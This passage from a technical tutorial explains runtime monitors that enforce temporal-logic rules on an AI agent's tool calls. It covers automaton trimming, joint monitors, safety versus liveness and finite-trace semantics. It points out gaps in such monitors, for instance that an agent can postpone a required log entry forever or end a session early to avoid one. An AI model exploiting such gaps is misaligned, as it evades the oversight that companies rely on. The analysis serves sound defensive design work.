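| open, no entry | ¬*c* ∧ ¬*x* | open, no entry |
| open, no entry | *c* ∧ ¬*x* | open, entry written |
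| open, no entry | *x* ∧ ¬*c* | closed, no entry |
| open, entry written | ¬*x* | open, entry written |
| open, entry written | *x* ∧ ¬*c* | closed, entry written |
| closed, entry written | ¬*c* | closed, entry written |
| closed, no entry | ¬*c* | closed, no entry |

The two "entry written" states are accepting because F *c* is already satisfied there. In "closed, no entry", the agent still has to write an entry but is no longer allowed to. A run can stay in that state forever by postponing F *c*, but it can never reach an accepting state, so the state is dead.

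Suppose the agent proposes to close the log before it has written anything. An untrimmed monitor allows the call because it leads to a successor state, "closed, no entry". For the rest of the session, the monitor blocks every attempt to write the entry and allows every other call, although the session can no longer satisfy the rule.

A trimmed monitor has no state "closed, no entry", so closing an empty log has no successor state and the monitor blocks the call. The log stays open, the agent can write its entry, and a second attempt to close the log then succeeds. Trimming reveals the ban on closing an empty log, which follows from the formula's two conditions together but isn't stated directly.

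The cycle in the definition of a live state must contain an accepting state, but published descriptions do not always include this condition. Paden, Liu and Cullen (2018), in *Accelerated Labeling of Discrete Abstractions for Planning Under LTL Specifications*, use a trimmed automaton to choose the movements of a self-driving car. They describe the states to keep as those that can reach a strongly connected component, but do not say that the component must be accepting. Following this description literally would keep "closed, no entry", which has a loop and is therefore a strongly connected component on its own. The omission does no harm in their example, which forbids the car to straddle two lanes in two consecutive moves, because that rule has no strong until and every cycle in its automaton is accepting.

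The pseudocode in d'Amorim and Roșu has a different gap. The text correctly defines which states to remove, but the pseudocode marks a component without accepting states only if no transition leaves it, and then marks any state whose transitions all lead to marked states. Neither rule marks a dead state that has both a loop and a transition into another dead component, so that state stays in the automaton. Implementing the definition is safer than implementing the pseudocode.

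Trimming can remove a large part of an automaton. One of the formulas that d'Amorim and Roșu tested was

(G(*a* ∨ F G *c*) ∧ G(*b* ∨ F G ¬*c*)) ∨ G *a* ∨ G *b*.

Removing the dead states reduced the formula's automaton from 12 states and 43 transitions to 6 states and 22 transitions. This makes the monitor's decisions correct, but it does not make the automaton as small as possible. If *a* and *b* each fail at some point, the first part of the formula requires *c* to be true forever from some event on and also false forever from some event on, which is impossible. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to G *a* ∨ G *b*, and two states are enough for that.

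### One monitor for each rule

A company might well split the audit rule into two rules, one from the auditors that requires an entry and one from the security team that requires closed logs to stay closed. It would then naturally run a separate monitor for each rule and allow any call that both monitors allow.

The monitor for F *c* has the states "entry due" and "entry written". The monitor for G(*x* → G ¬*c*) has the states "open" and "closed". All four states are live, so trimming changes nothing. If the agent proposes to close the log first, the first monitor stays in "entry due" and the second moves to "closed". Neither set of active states is empty, so the monitors wrongly let the call run, as the untrimmed monitor did.

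Each monitor gives the correct result for its own rule. After the log is closed, the continuation {*c*}∅∅∅… would satisfy F *c*, and ∅∅∅… would satisfy the security team's rule. The theorem guarantees a legal continuation for each rule separately, but in this case no continuation satisfies both.

A joint monitor avoids the mistake. We can build one by translating the whole conjunction as one formula, or by combining the two automata into one whose states are pairs and which accepts only if both parts accept. Either way, we have to trim after combining, because a pair can be dead even if each of its parts is live in its own automaton, as with "entry due" and "closed".

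This can also happen without any duty to do something eventually. d'Amorim and Roșu discuss the formula

G(*a* ∨ X G *c*) ∧ G(*b* ∨ X G ¬*c*),

which contains no strong until. After an event where neither *a* nor *b* is true, the first half requires *c* at every later event and the second half forbids it. Separate monitors would let that event through. They would then block every further call, because one monitor refuses the calls with *c* and the other refuses those without it. A joint monitor blocks the event itself.

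The only mistake separate monitors can make is to allow a call that a joint monitor would block. If one of them blocks a call, no continuation satisfies its rule, so a joint monitor would block the call too. Separate monitors make no mistakes if the rules share no propositions and any combination of propositions can occur in one step, because we can then merge legal continuations for each rule event by event. The "one call per step" constraint breaks the second condition. For example, X *a* and X *b* share no propositions, but an agent that makes one call at a time cannot satisfy both because they require different calls at the next step.

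A joint monitor can be very large. Ten separate automata with three states each have 30 states in total, while their combination can have 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A reasonable compromise is to build one joint monitor for each group of rules that share propositions, although this can still miss a conflict when rules in different groups compete for the same step.

### What the update costs

Suppose the trimmed automaton has 20 states. The monitor can store S in 20 bits, one for each state. For every active state, it looks up the successors under the proposed letter, also stored as 20 bits, and then combines the results. This takes at most 20 lookups per call, no matter how many calls the agent has already made.

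The alternative is to build a deterministic automaton in advance, with one state for each value S can take. A set of twenty states has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. The following table gives the worst case for a rule with ten propositions, and therefore 1,024 letters, if we store a successor for each pair of state and letter.

| | Tracking sets of states | Deterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the current position | 20 bits | up to 20 bits |
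| Entries in the transition table | 20,480 | up to 1,073,741,824 |
| Size of the table | 51 kilobytes | up to 2.7 gigabytes |
| Lookups per call | up to 20 | 1 |

Both monitors need about the same memory to record their current state or set of states. But a deterministic monitor must also store its transition table, which a state-set monitor computes piece by piece during the session. Saving 19 lookups hardly matters when each call also involves a language model and a tool.

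We can always determinise the trimmed automaton, even for rules such as F G ¬*t* that have no deterministic Büchi automaton. After trimming, the monitor only checks whether the set of active states is empty, so it can ignore which states are accepting. This leaves an ordinary automaton on finite sequences, which the subset construction can always determinise. Spot's *Translating an LTL formula into a monitor* lists the steps in order: translate the formula, remove the components that cannot reach an accepting cycle, discard the acceptance condition, determinise, and minimise. If the user accepts a nondeterministic monitor, a simplification that takes less computation can replace the last two steps. By default, Spot tries both and keeps the smaller result.

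The worst case is rare for rules people actually write. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart built a minimised deterministic monitor for each of 97 usable LTL formulas from a well-known collection of specifications for real software. For 43 formulas, no finite prefix could show whether the formula holds or fails, so the monitor had a single state. For each of the other 54, the monitor had fewer states than the two Büchi automata it came from, one for the formula and one for its negation. The comparison is not quite fair because the Büchi automata were not minimal, and Bauer and colleagues expect tracking sets to need less memory if the nondeterministic automata are minimised first. In theory, the size of the deterministic monitor can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and for some formulas no smaller one exists. Either method works for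 a few short rules, but tracking sets is the safer default for a long conjunction.

The monitor can sometimes stop checking a rule before the session ends. d'Amorim and Roșu look for states from which a run can continue whatever letters arrive, and merge them into one state called "neverViolate". Once S contains this state, S can never become empty, so the monitor can stop checking the rule. For one formula with three nested untils, merging reduced 12 states and 51 transitions to this single state. The automaton for our payment rule also reduces to this state.

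For agents, deciding which propositions are true may take far more computation than updating the set of active states. Checking the recipient's address takes almost none, but evaluating a proposition such as "this message reveals confidential information" may require a call to another model. The monitor does not have to evaluate every proposition at every call. Under the mail rule, for instance, *s* makes no difference while the only active state is "free to send".

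d'Amorim and Roșu arrange the tests for each state in a decision tree, and use estimates of each test's cost and of how often it comes out true to find the cheapest tree. In their example, three tests cost 10, 5 and 20 units, and the tree brings the expected cost down from 35 to 30. Finding the best tree is hard in general, but their program simply tries all of them, since formulas usually have few propositions.

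### Monitoring without an automaton

Formula progression does the same job by rewriting the rule after each event into the condition that later events must satisfy. Propositions become true or false according to the letter, X φ becomes φ, and φ U ψ unfolds by one step as in the translation to an automaton. The rule (G ¬*r*) ∨ (G ¬*s*) stays the same after an empty letter and becomes G ¬*s* after {*r*}. A later {*s*} would turn it into "false", so the monitor blocks that call.

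The audit rule needs more work. If the agent closes the log first, the rule becomes

F *c* ∧ G(*x* → G ¬*c*) ∧ G ¬*c*.

No trace can satisfy this formula, but simple rewriting does not reduce it to "false". A progression monitor must therefore test after each step whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. This test has the same purpose as trimming, but the monitor must run it during the session, while an automaton needs trimming only once. In the worst case, the formula also doubles in length at each step. Simplification keeps the number of different remaining formulas finite, so a program can store test results and reuse them.

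Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, compared progression with deterministic automata built in advance. One of their test sets had 3,637 pairs of a formula and a trace from business processes. Each formula was a conjunction of many constraints extracted from real event logs. With a limit of 180 seconds per pair, the automaton method finished 2,621 pairs and progression finished 3,535. Almost all of the automaton method's failures happened while it was still building the automaton. When it succeeded, it was faster, with a median time of 0.01 seconds against 0.19 for progression. A combined monitor, which starts with progression and switches to the automaton once a second thread has built it, finished 3,577 pairs. All the methods gave the same verdicts.

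These results matter most when joining many rules into one monitor. Winkler and colleagues did not test a monitor that tracks sets of states, which would have avoided the second of the two exponential steps. They also point out that a longer construction can be worthwhile if the same rule applies to many traces, as it usually does when a company's agent runs thousands of sessions under one policy. Progression is more attractive when each session has its own rule or when rules involve arithmetic on stored values. Of 36 such arithmetic problems, progression solved 32 and their best automaton method solved 19.

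For some formulas, a monitor needs neither an automaton nor a satisfiability test. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) shows when it is enough to evaluate the formula on the prefix, which takes time proportional to the length of the prefix times the length of the formula. For safety rules, the condition is that every bad prefix is informative, meaning that the violation is already visible in the events so far. Some bad prefixes are not informative. For example, G(*p* ∨ X false) is equivalent to G *p*, because "false" cannot hold at the next event. A violation is therefore inevitable as soon as *p* fails, but direct evaluation detects it only after one more event.

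The rule G(*x* → X(*a* ∧ *b*)) from the earlier example of closing a customer's account behaves the same way once we add the "one call per step" constraint. Direct evaluation would allow the closure and discover the problem only at the next call. This one-event delay is tolerable in an audit, but a monitor that blocks calls would already have let the harmful one through.

Bauer and colleagues concede that a verdict on an uninformative prefix can be harder for a user to understand, and the same is true for an agent. If the monitor refuses to close the log, a message that the call violates the rules is puzzling, because neither half of the rule forbids closing a log. The monitor can give a better message by searching the automaton forward from the active states for a state where the blocked call is allowed. Here it finds "open, entry written", and the path to that state shows that the agent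 needs to write an entry first.

### Recognising when a rule is satisfied

The set S shows whether a violation has become inevitable, but not whether one has become impossible. Bauer and colleagues detect both by also tracking a second automaton, built from the negation of the rule. They negate the formula before translating it, which is much easier than complementing a finished Büchi automaton. Once both automata have been trimmed, the monitor updates a set of active states for each one at every event and gives one of three verdicts.

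| Set for the rule | Set for its negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| non-empty | non-empty | ? |
| empty | non-empty | false |
| non-empty | empty | true |

The sets cannot both be empty, because every infinite continuation satisfies either the rule or its negation. If the negated rule's set is empty, then by the central theorem no continuation violates the original rule, so the verdict is "true".

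For example, a customer-service rule may require an agent to confirm the user's identity before it opens an order. The proposition *i* is true when the agent confirms the identity, and *o* is true when it opens an order. The rule is ¬*o* W *i*, and its negation is ¬*i* U (*o* ∧ ¬*i*), which means that the agent opens an order before any confirmation. While the agent only answers general questions, the sets of active states for the rule and its negation are both non-empty, and the verdict is "?". If the agent confirms the identity, the set for the negation becomes empty and the verdict changes to "true". If it tries to open an order first, the call would empty the set for the rule. A monitor that only observes would then report "false", while one that enforces the rule blocks the call and stays at "?".

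The second set never changes which calls the monitor blocks, but it can reduce the monitor's work. Bollig proves that "true" and "false" are permanent, so the monitor can drop the identity rule for the rest of the session once the agent has confirmed the user. The second set can also show that the agent has completed a task. For F *c*, the verdict becomes "true" when the agent writes the audit entry. The "neverViolate" state of d'Amorim and Roșu does not show this, because it covers both rules that are already satisfied and rules like the payment rule, whose verdict remains "?" however the session goes. Bauer and colleagues criticise merging these two cases for this reason. Their own generator, LTL3 Tools, produces monitors with all three verdicts.

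Blocking requires a joint monitor, but separate monitors can establish the verdict "true" one rule at a time. This works because all continuations satisfy both rules exactly when all satisfy the first and all satisfy the second.

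## Safety, liveness and the limits of blocking

The monitor blocks a call exactly when no continuation could satisfy the rule. This prevents every violation of the mail rule. However, the monitor never blocks anything under the payment rule, G(*p* → F *l*), so an agent can keep making payments without ever logging one. The outcomes differ because traces violate the two rules in different ways.

### Violations with and without a bad prefix

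Every trace that violates the mail rule has a bad prefix, which ends with the unapproved outside mail. A trace violates the payment rule by continuing forever without a log entry. Such a trace has no bad prefix, because the agent could always write the entry next.

Leslie Lamport drew this distinction in 1977. Informally, safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, use exact definitions:

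- A rule is a safety property if every infinite trace that violates it has a bad prefix.
- A rule is a liveness property if every finite prefix has a continuation that satisfies it, so that no prefix is bad.

A rule can be both a safety rule and a liveness rule only if every trace satisfies it, because a trace that violates a safety rule must have a bad prefix, and liveness rules have no bad prefixes. Many rules are neither. The audit rule, F *c* ∧ G(*x* → G ¬*c*), has bad prefixes, such as closing the log and then writing an entry, so it is not a liveness rule. It is not a safety rule either, because an agent that never writes an entry and never closes the log violates it without producing a bad prefix.

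The safety closure of a rule is the set of infinite traces with no bad prefix for that rule. It contains every trace that satisfies the rule, because each prefix of such a trace has a legal continuation. The closure is itself a safety property, because any trace outside it has a bad prefix, and every infinite continuation of that prefix is also outside it.

The closure is also the strongest safety property that the rule implies, because every trace in the closure satisfies any other safety property that the rule implies. Each prefix of such a trace can be continued into a trace that satisfies the rule, and therefore the safety property. No prefix is bad for the safety property, so the original trace satisfies it.

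Alpern and Schneider use the closure to split a rule into a safety part and a liveness part. Write *R* for the set of traces that satisfy the rule and *C* for its safety closure. Let *L* contain all the traces in *R* and all the traces outside *C*. Then *L* is a liveness property: if a prefix is bad for the rule, all its continuations are outside *C* and therefore in *L*, and if it is not bad, it has a continuation in *R*. A trace in both *C* and *L* must be in *R*, so

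*R* = *C* ∩ *L*.

For the audit rule, the safety closure is (¬*x* W *c*) ∧ G(*x* → G ¬*c*). The agent may not close the log before writing an entry, and may not write one after closing it. Adding the liveness property F *c* gives the full rule. The two departments' version, F *c* and G(*x* → G ¬*c*), also combines a liveness property with a safety property, but its safety property is weaker than the closure, which is why separate monitors let the agent close an empty log.

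### What the monitor enforces

The monitor allows every call in an infinite trace exactly when the trace belongs to the rule's safety closure. It allows every call exactly when the active-state set is non-empty after every prefix. Since the set is non-empty exactly when the prefix is not bad, this means that the trace has no bad prefix, which is the definition of belonging to the closure. If the agent also proposes calls that the monitor blocks, those calls never enter the trace, so the calls that run still form no bad prefix.

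The algorithm loses the rest of the rule in CHECK. An accepting run must visit accepting states infinitely often, but after trimming, CHECK only tests whether any live state remains. The monitor would make the same decisions if every live state were accepting.

Alpern and Schneider call this modified automaton the closure of the original one. It accepts a trace if the trace has any infinite run through live states. If the set of active states never becomes empty, each prefix has a finite run, but different prefixes could have different runs. These finite runs form a tree in which each node has finitely many children, and it has branches of every finite length. By König's lemma, the tree has an infinite branch, which is the run we need. The automaton's closure therefore accepts exactly the safety closure of the rule.

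The following table gives the closure for several rules from the earlier examples.

| Rule | Type | What the monitor enforces |
|---|---|---|
| G(*r* → (¬*s* W *a*)) | safety | the rule itself |
| G(*r* → (¬*s* U *a*)) | neither | G(*r* → (¬*s* W *a*)) |
| F *c* ∧ G(*x* → G ¬*c*) | neither | (¬*x* W *c*) ∧ G(*x* → G ¬*c*) |
| G(*p* → F *l*) | liveness | nothing |
| F G ¬*t* | liveness | nothing |

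The second row is the mail rule with U in place of W. The monitor blocks the same calls under both rules, because an approval could still arrive after any legal prefix. Someone who confuses U with W here therefore won't notice the mistake from the blocked calls.

### Postponing the log forever

The payment automaton has two states, "nothing owed" and "log owed". Both are live and have a transition for every letter, so the set of active states can never become empty.

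Suppose the agent pays a supplier and then only looks up invoices. The trace is {*p*}∅∅∅…, and the active state is "log owed" after every event. The monitor allows each look-up because the agent could still write the log entry later. Each decision is correct, but together they allow a trace that violates the rule.

Alpern and Schneider show that an automaton without dead states describes a liveness property exactly when its closure accepts every trace, and a safety property exactly when its closure accepts the same traces as the original. One of their liveness examples is starvation freedom, which requires that a process requesting a shared resource eventually gets it. Its automaton has the same shape as the payment rule's.

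Running such a test before installing a rule makes sense, because a company that loads the payment rule into the monitor will see no error and might assume that the monitor is enforcing it.

### Adding a deadline

The usual repair is to say how long the agent may wait. Suppose the log entry must come in the same call as the payment or within the next three calls:

G(*p* → (*l* ∨ X *l* ∨ X X *l* ∨ X X X *l*)).

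The rule that a log entry must follow each payment within three calls is a safety property, because a violation is certain once three calls have passed without an entry. An automaton for it has the states "nothing owed", "three left", "two left" and "one left", all of them live. A payment without a log entry leads from "nothing owed" to "three left". Each further call without an entry reduces the number by one until "one left", which has no transition for a letter without *l*, the log entry. An entry always leads back to "nothing owed".

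| Proposed call | Letter | Decision | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay the first supplier | {*p*} | allow | three left |
| look up the next invoice | ∅ | allow | two left |
| pay the second supplier | {*p*} | allow | one left |
| look up the account balance | ∅ | block | one left |
| write a log entry | {*l*} | allow | nothing owed |

The second payment does not restart the count, because the first payment's deadline comes earlier and a log entry that meets that deadline covers both payments. The monitor blocks the otherwise harmless balance look-up because it would use up the last call in which the agent can log the first payment. At that point, the monitor would block any other call that did not write a log entry.

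Any infinite trace that meets the new rule's deadline also satisfies the old payment rule. As Schneider points out, a monitor can always enforce a policy by enforcing a stronger one, but the stronger policy may forbid acceptable behaviour or, in the extreme case, all behaviour. Without the deadline, an agent that pays ten invoices in a row can finish with one log entry for all of them. With the deadline, it can make at most three payments per entry, so it needs four entries. The deadline must also allow for any look-up the agent needs before writing the entry.

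Several deadlines can compete for the same calls. Suppose each payment also needs a receipt within three calls, and the agent can make only one call per step. After the payment and one look-up, the next two calls must be the log entry and the receipt. A joint monitor that includes the one-call-per-step constraint therefore blocks a second look-up. Separate monitors would allow it and then block every further call.

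Longer deadlines also need more states. A deadline of *n* calls takes *n* + 1 states with this construction, and the state counts of independent deadlines multiply. Two separate duties with deadlines of 100 calls each take up to 101² = 10,201 states.

A monitor can enforce a deadline counted in calls, but not one measured in seconds. Schneider discusses a policy that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since a violation shows as soon as the time runs out. But a monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the policy counts execution steps instead, the monitor can prevent a violation by stopping the program before the last step. A monitor can enforce only safety properties, and the version in seconds shows that it can't enforce all of them.

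*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes a compiler that enforces this restriction. The system, BPFence, monitors programs inside the Linux kernel, and its policies can require, for example, that a process close every file within five seconds of opening it. When such a deadline expires, the monitor has no event to block, so the compiler accepts the policy only if its response is an alert. If this clause is added to a policy that blocks calls, the compiler rejects the combined policy until its response is changed to an alert.

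An agent's monitor can still use elapsed time to decide which calls to block. For example, once five minutes have passed since an unlogged payment, it can refuse every call except the log entry. This stops the agent from making other calls first, but it does not ensure that the entry arrives on time.

### Why stopping a program enforces only safety

A more sophisticated monitor would not solve the problem if it could still only watch a program and stop it. Schneider proved this in three steps.

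The monitor observes only the current execution, so it can enforce only policies that can be checked on each execution separately. This already rules out an exact ban on information leaks.

The monitor also has no access to future steps, and the program might end at any time. So the monitor must stop the program before it reaches a point where the execution so far would be unacceptable as a complete execution, even if later steps could make up for it. An enforceable policy must therefore reject every extension of an execution that it rejects.

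The monitor must reject a violating execution after finitely many steps, because it can never observe an infinite execution in full.

Together, these conditions mean that every violation has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair, so the policy is a safety property. The payment rule is not a safety property, because to reject {*p*}∅∅∅…, the monitor would have to intervene after some number of empty letters, and it would then also reject the session in which the log entry comes next. If a session that ends with an unlogged payment counts as a violation, the second step requires the monitor to prevent every payment that isn't logged in the same call.

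Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot force the seller to act. The three-call deadline has the same weakness, since the agent can pay and then make no further calls.

Schneider's monitors terminate the program, whereas the monitor for agents refuses a call and lets the agent try another. Schneider concludes that this variation does not let monitors enforce any additional policies. A monitor that could only refuse, and never terminate, would enforce fewer policies, because under some safety properties an execution can reach a point where no further step is acceptable.

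### Holding calls back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, accept this result for monitors that can only allow an action or halt the program. They prove that such monitors can enforce a property if and only if it is a safety property, it allows the program to do nothing, and a computer can check any finite execution against it. They argue that real monitors can do more, and model them as edit automata, which can suppress an action, insert one, or suppress an action and insert it later.

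An edit automaton can enforce the payment rule by holding back each unlogged payment, and everything after it, until a log entry comes.

| Agent requests | What the monitor runs |
|---|---|
| pay a supplier | nothing yet |
| look up the next invoice | nothing yet |
| write a log entry | the payment, the look-up and the log entry, in that order |

If the entry never comes, the payment never happens and the rule still holds. If it comes, all the calls run in the order the agent requested them. Databases handle transactions similarly, collecting changes and making them visible only when the transaction completes.

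This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. Such a property defines validity for both finite and infinite executions, and an infinite execution is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. At each valid prefix, the monitor can release the actions it has held back. All safety properties are infinite renewal properties. The payment rule is too, if a finite execution counts as valid when every payment in it has its log entry.

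Some liveness properties do not qualify. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that must close every resource it opens but always opens the next one before closing the previous one. It eventually closes each resource, but after its first action at least one is always open, so the monitor would hold back its actions forever. The same would happen to an agent that always has either an unlogged payment or an open ticket.

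For language agents, the main difficulty is that the model usually needs the result of one call before it can choose the next. In the table above, the agent requests a log entry before its two earlier calls have run. If the entry must contain the payment's reference number, the agent cannot write it until the payment goes through, but the monitor blocks the payment until the agent writes the entry.

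The monitor could return an invented result, but the agent might then tell the customer that the money is on its way. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, see what the program does with the reply and then decide not to send the email. Delaying an action can also change its effect, as with an order to buy shares at the current price.

Holding back tool calls works when the agent doesn't need their results. For example, an outgoing email can wait in a queue, and the agent can continue once it gets a reply saying that the email is queued.

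Inserting calls is often more practical than delaying them. The monitor could write the log entry itself after each payment, if it has the necessary access. Or the company could change the payment tool so that one call both pays and logs. The agent could then no longer pay without logging, and the company could replace the rule with G(*p* → *l*), a safety property that the monitor can check without remembering earlier calls.

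### A theorem about irreversible calls

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies these ideas to agents whose calls nobody can take back. The paper studies a gate that decides on each call before it runs, based on the calls that have already run. The gate has to meet two conditions:

- It is sound if the calls that run never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes.
- It is transparent if it runs every call immediately and unchanged whenever the whole sequence of proposed calls satisfies the policy.

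The theorem applies to policies that at least one trace satisfies. A gate for such a policy can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's type of machine can recognise the prefixes that are not bad. Ray's machines can also store data values and keep a separate counter for each customer or account, so they can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient. A finite automaton cannot do this if the number of recipients is unlimited. The theorem assumes that the gate is always told correctly which propositions are true, which real labellers cannot guarantee.

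The definition of soundness is too weak for the half of this theorem that says gates cannot enforce policies other than safety properties. The payment rule has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allows everything is sound by definition. It is also transparent, so it would count as enforcing the rule. Ray justifies the definition by pointing out that, for safety properties, an infinite trace without bad prefixes satisfies the policy. This does not hold for other policies, so soundness must also require that if infinitely many calls run, their trace satisfies the policy itself.

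With that correction, the proof works. Suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace violates it without having a bad prefix. Let the agent propose the calls of this trace one by one. At each step, the calls so far, including the proposed one, also begin some trace that satisfies the policy. A transparent gate must allow the proposed call in a session that follows the satisfying trace. The gate has the same information in both sessions, so it must allow the call here too. It therefore allows every call in the violating trace and is not sound.

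Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation, which has the same form as the payment rule. If the agent proposes a payment, a transparent gate must allow it, because a confirmation may follow. If the agent then makes one look-up after another, the gate must allow each of them for the same reason. The money is then spent without a confirmation ever arriving. An edit automaton could hold the payment back, but a transparent gate has to run it at once.

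Letting the gate replace calls does not help, because replacing the payment with an equivalent one leaves the problem in place, and replacing it with anything else changes a session that might have complied. Ray also shows that random decisions do not extend enforcement beyond safety properties.

The three-call deadline avoids the contradiction by giving up transparency. It blocks the balance look-up even in a session where the agent would have logged its payment one call later.

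### Rules whose verdict never settles

A monitor that only observes can have a similar problem. Suppose an agent must keep reporting to its supervisor during a task with no fixed end. If *p* now stands for sending a report, the rule is G F *p*, which requires infinitely many reports.

No finite prefix can show whether the agent satisfies this rule. After any prefix, the agent might report at every event from then on, which would satisfy the rule, or never report again, which would violate it. The rule and its negation, F G ¬*p*, are both liveness properties, so the active-state sets for both are never empty and the verdict is always "?".

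A rule is monitorable if every prefix has some finite continuation after which the verdict is permanently "true" or "false". G F *p* is not monitorable, because no prefix has such a continuation. The payment rule isn't either, because after any prefix the agent could still satisfy it by writing a log entry and stopping, or violate it by making one more payment and never logging it. Such rules are common in practice, and nearly half the formulas Bauer and colleagues tested were not monitorable.

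Other liveness properties are monitorable. Under F *c*, for example, a single audit entry makes the verdict "true".

All safety properties are monitorable. If a prefix can be extended to a bad prefix, the verdict on that extension is "false". If it can't, no infinite continuation can violate the rule, so the verdict is already "true".

A rule can fail to be monitorable and still be worth enforcing. Suppose a customer-service agent must confirm the user's identity before opening an order and must also keep sending reports:

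(¬*o* W *i*) ∧ G F *p*.

Until the agent has confirmed the identity, the monitor blocks any attempt to open an order. This enforces the rule's entire safety closure, ¬*o* W *i*. Once the identity is confirmed, only the reporting duty remains, so the verdict stays at "?" forever.

Galletta avoids permanent uncertainty by requiring a time limit for every duty in a BPFence policy. The monitor's verdict is "ok", "pending" or "violated", where "pending" means that some duty is unmet but still within its time limit. No single duty can keep the verdict pending forever, because every limit is finite. The reporting rule could, for example, require a report in every three consecutive calls, G(*p* ∨ X *p* ∨ X X *p*). The monitor would then block the third call in a row that isn't a report.

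## Finite sessions and unfinished duties

Under the payment rule, G(*p* → F *l*), the monitor never has a reason to block an event, because the agent could always write the log entry later. But an agent's session ends, and the agent can't log a payment after that. If the monitor treats the end of the session as an event it can refuse, it can keep the session open until the agent has logged its payments.

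### LTL on finite traces

LTLf uses the formulas of LTL but interprets them on finite, non-empty traces. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define it much as follows, for a trace with *n* events:

| Formula | True at position *k* when |
|---|---|
| F φ | φ is true at some *j* with *k* ≤ *j* ≤ *n* |
| G φ | φ is true at every *j* with *k* ≤ *j* ≤ *n* |
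| φ U ψ | ψ is true at some *j* with *k* ≤ *j* ≤ *n*, and φ is true at every *i* with *k* ≤ *i* < *j* |
| X φ (strong next) | *k* < *n*, and φ is true at *k* + 1 |
| X_w φ (weak next) | *k* = *n*, or φ is true at *k* + 1 |

F *l* now requires a log entry before the session ends. The session {*p*}∅, a payment followed by a look-up, therefore violates the payment rule. In LTL, the same two letters were only a prefix, and the rest of the trace could still satisfy or violate the rule.

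Some formulas mean something quite different on finite traces. On an infinite trace, the reporting rule G F *p*, where *p* is a report, requires infinitely many reports. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it requires only that the last event be a report, because F *p* must also hold at the last position, which has no later positions. F G *p* means the same thing there. An agent can therefore satisfy the rule by reporting only once, at the end, but it violates the rule if it reports after every step and then sends a goodbye message.

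The two versions of "next" differ only at the last event, where the strong one is false and the weak one is true. This difference affects the three-call deadline, G(*p* → (*l* ∨ X *l* ∨ X X *l* ∨ X X X *l*)). An agent that pays and immediately ends the session breaks the rule under the strong next but not under the weak one. With the weak next, an agent could therefore avoid the log entry by ending the session before the third call after each payment.

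Notation varies between tools. De Giacomo and Vardi write the strong next as ◦, while Elkoussy and Perez write it as X in AgentLTL. In Spot, X is the weak next and X[!] is the strong one. Faella (2023) reported Spot's translation of X as a probable bug on the Spot mailing list because he expected the strong version. A rule copied from one tool to another can therefore change meaning without causing an error.

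### Adding an end event

We can keep the Büchi construction by adding a proposition *e*, meaning that the session has ended. A session with *n* events becomes an infinite trace of *n* ordinary letters followed by {*e*} repeated forever.

The old formula does not always work on this trace. Suppose every call must carry a ticket number, which we write as G *g*. The finite session {*g*}{*g*} satisfies this rule, but {*g*}{*g*}{*e*}{*e*}… violates it because end events have no ticket numbers. A monitor with this formula would never let a session end. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, studied which formulas can be reused this way and noted that earlier work had wrongly assumed they all can. The payment and mail rules can be, because end events contain no payments, log entries, reads or mails.

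The general solution, also from De Giacomo and Vardi, restricts every temporal operator to the events before the end. Writing φ′ for the translation of φ, we replace

- X φ with X(¬*e* ∧ φ′), and X_w φ with X(*e* ∨ φ′);
- F φ with F(¬*e* ∧ φ′), and G φ with G(*e* ∨ φ′);
- φ U ψ with φ′ U (¬*e* ∧ ψ′).

We then add ¬*e* ∧ (¬*e* U G *e*), so that the session has at least one event, eventually ends and never resumes. We also require all other propositions to be false once *e* is true.

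Spot's command `ltlfilt --from-ltlf` does this kind of translation, using a proposition "alive" in place of ¬*e*. Spot's manual page *Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics* warns against copying the formulas from the literature. The 2013 paper leaves φ untranslated in φ U ψ, and a later paper corrects this but omits the requirement for a first event.

*SAT-based Explicit LTLf Satisfiability Checking* (2018) uses a different encoding, which marks the last ordinary event instead of adding an event after it. This works for testing whether any trace satisfies a formula, but it suits a monitor less well because when an agent proposes a call, nobody knows yet whether it will be the last.

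### The payment rule with an end

The translated payment rule is

G(*e* ∨ ¬*p* ∨ F(¬*e* ∧ *l*)) ∧ (¬*e* U G *e*).

If the trace always starts with the user's request, we can leave out the condition that the session has a first event. The automaton then has four states before trimming.

| State | Letter satisfies | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| nothing owed | ¬*e* ∧ (¬*p* ∨ *l*) | nothing owed |
| nothing owed | ¬*e* ∧ *p* ∧ ¬*l* | log owed |
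| nothing owed | *e* | ended |
| log owed | ¬*e* ∧ *l* | nothing owed |
| log owed | ¬*e* ∧ ¬*l* | log owed |
| log owed | *e* | ended, log owed |
| ended | *e* | ended |
| ended, log owed | *e* | ended, log owed |

Only "ended" is accepting. The state "ended, log owed" is dead because the log entry had to come before the end of the session, so trimming removes it. "Log owed" then has no transition for the letter {*e*}, so the monitor blocks the end of the session.

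| Event | Letter | Decision | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| user asks the agent to pay an invoice | ∅ | none needed | nothing owed |
| agent pays the supplier | {*p*} | allow | log owed |
| agent tries to end the session | {*e*} | block | log owed |
| agent writes a log entry | {*l*} | allow | nothing owed |
| agent tries to end the session | {*e*} | allow | ended |

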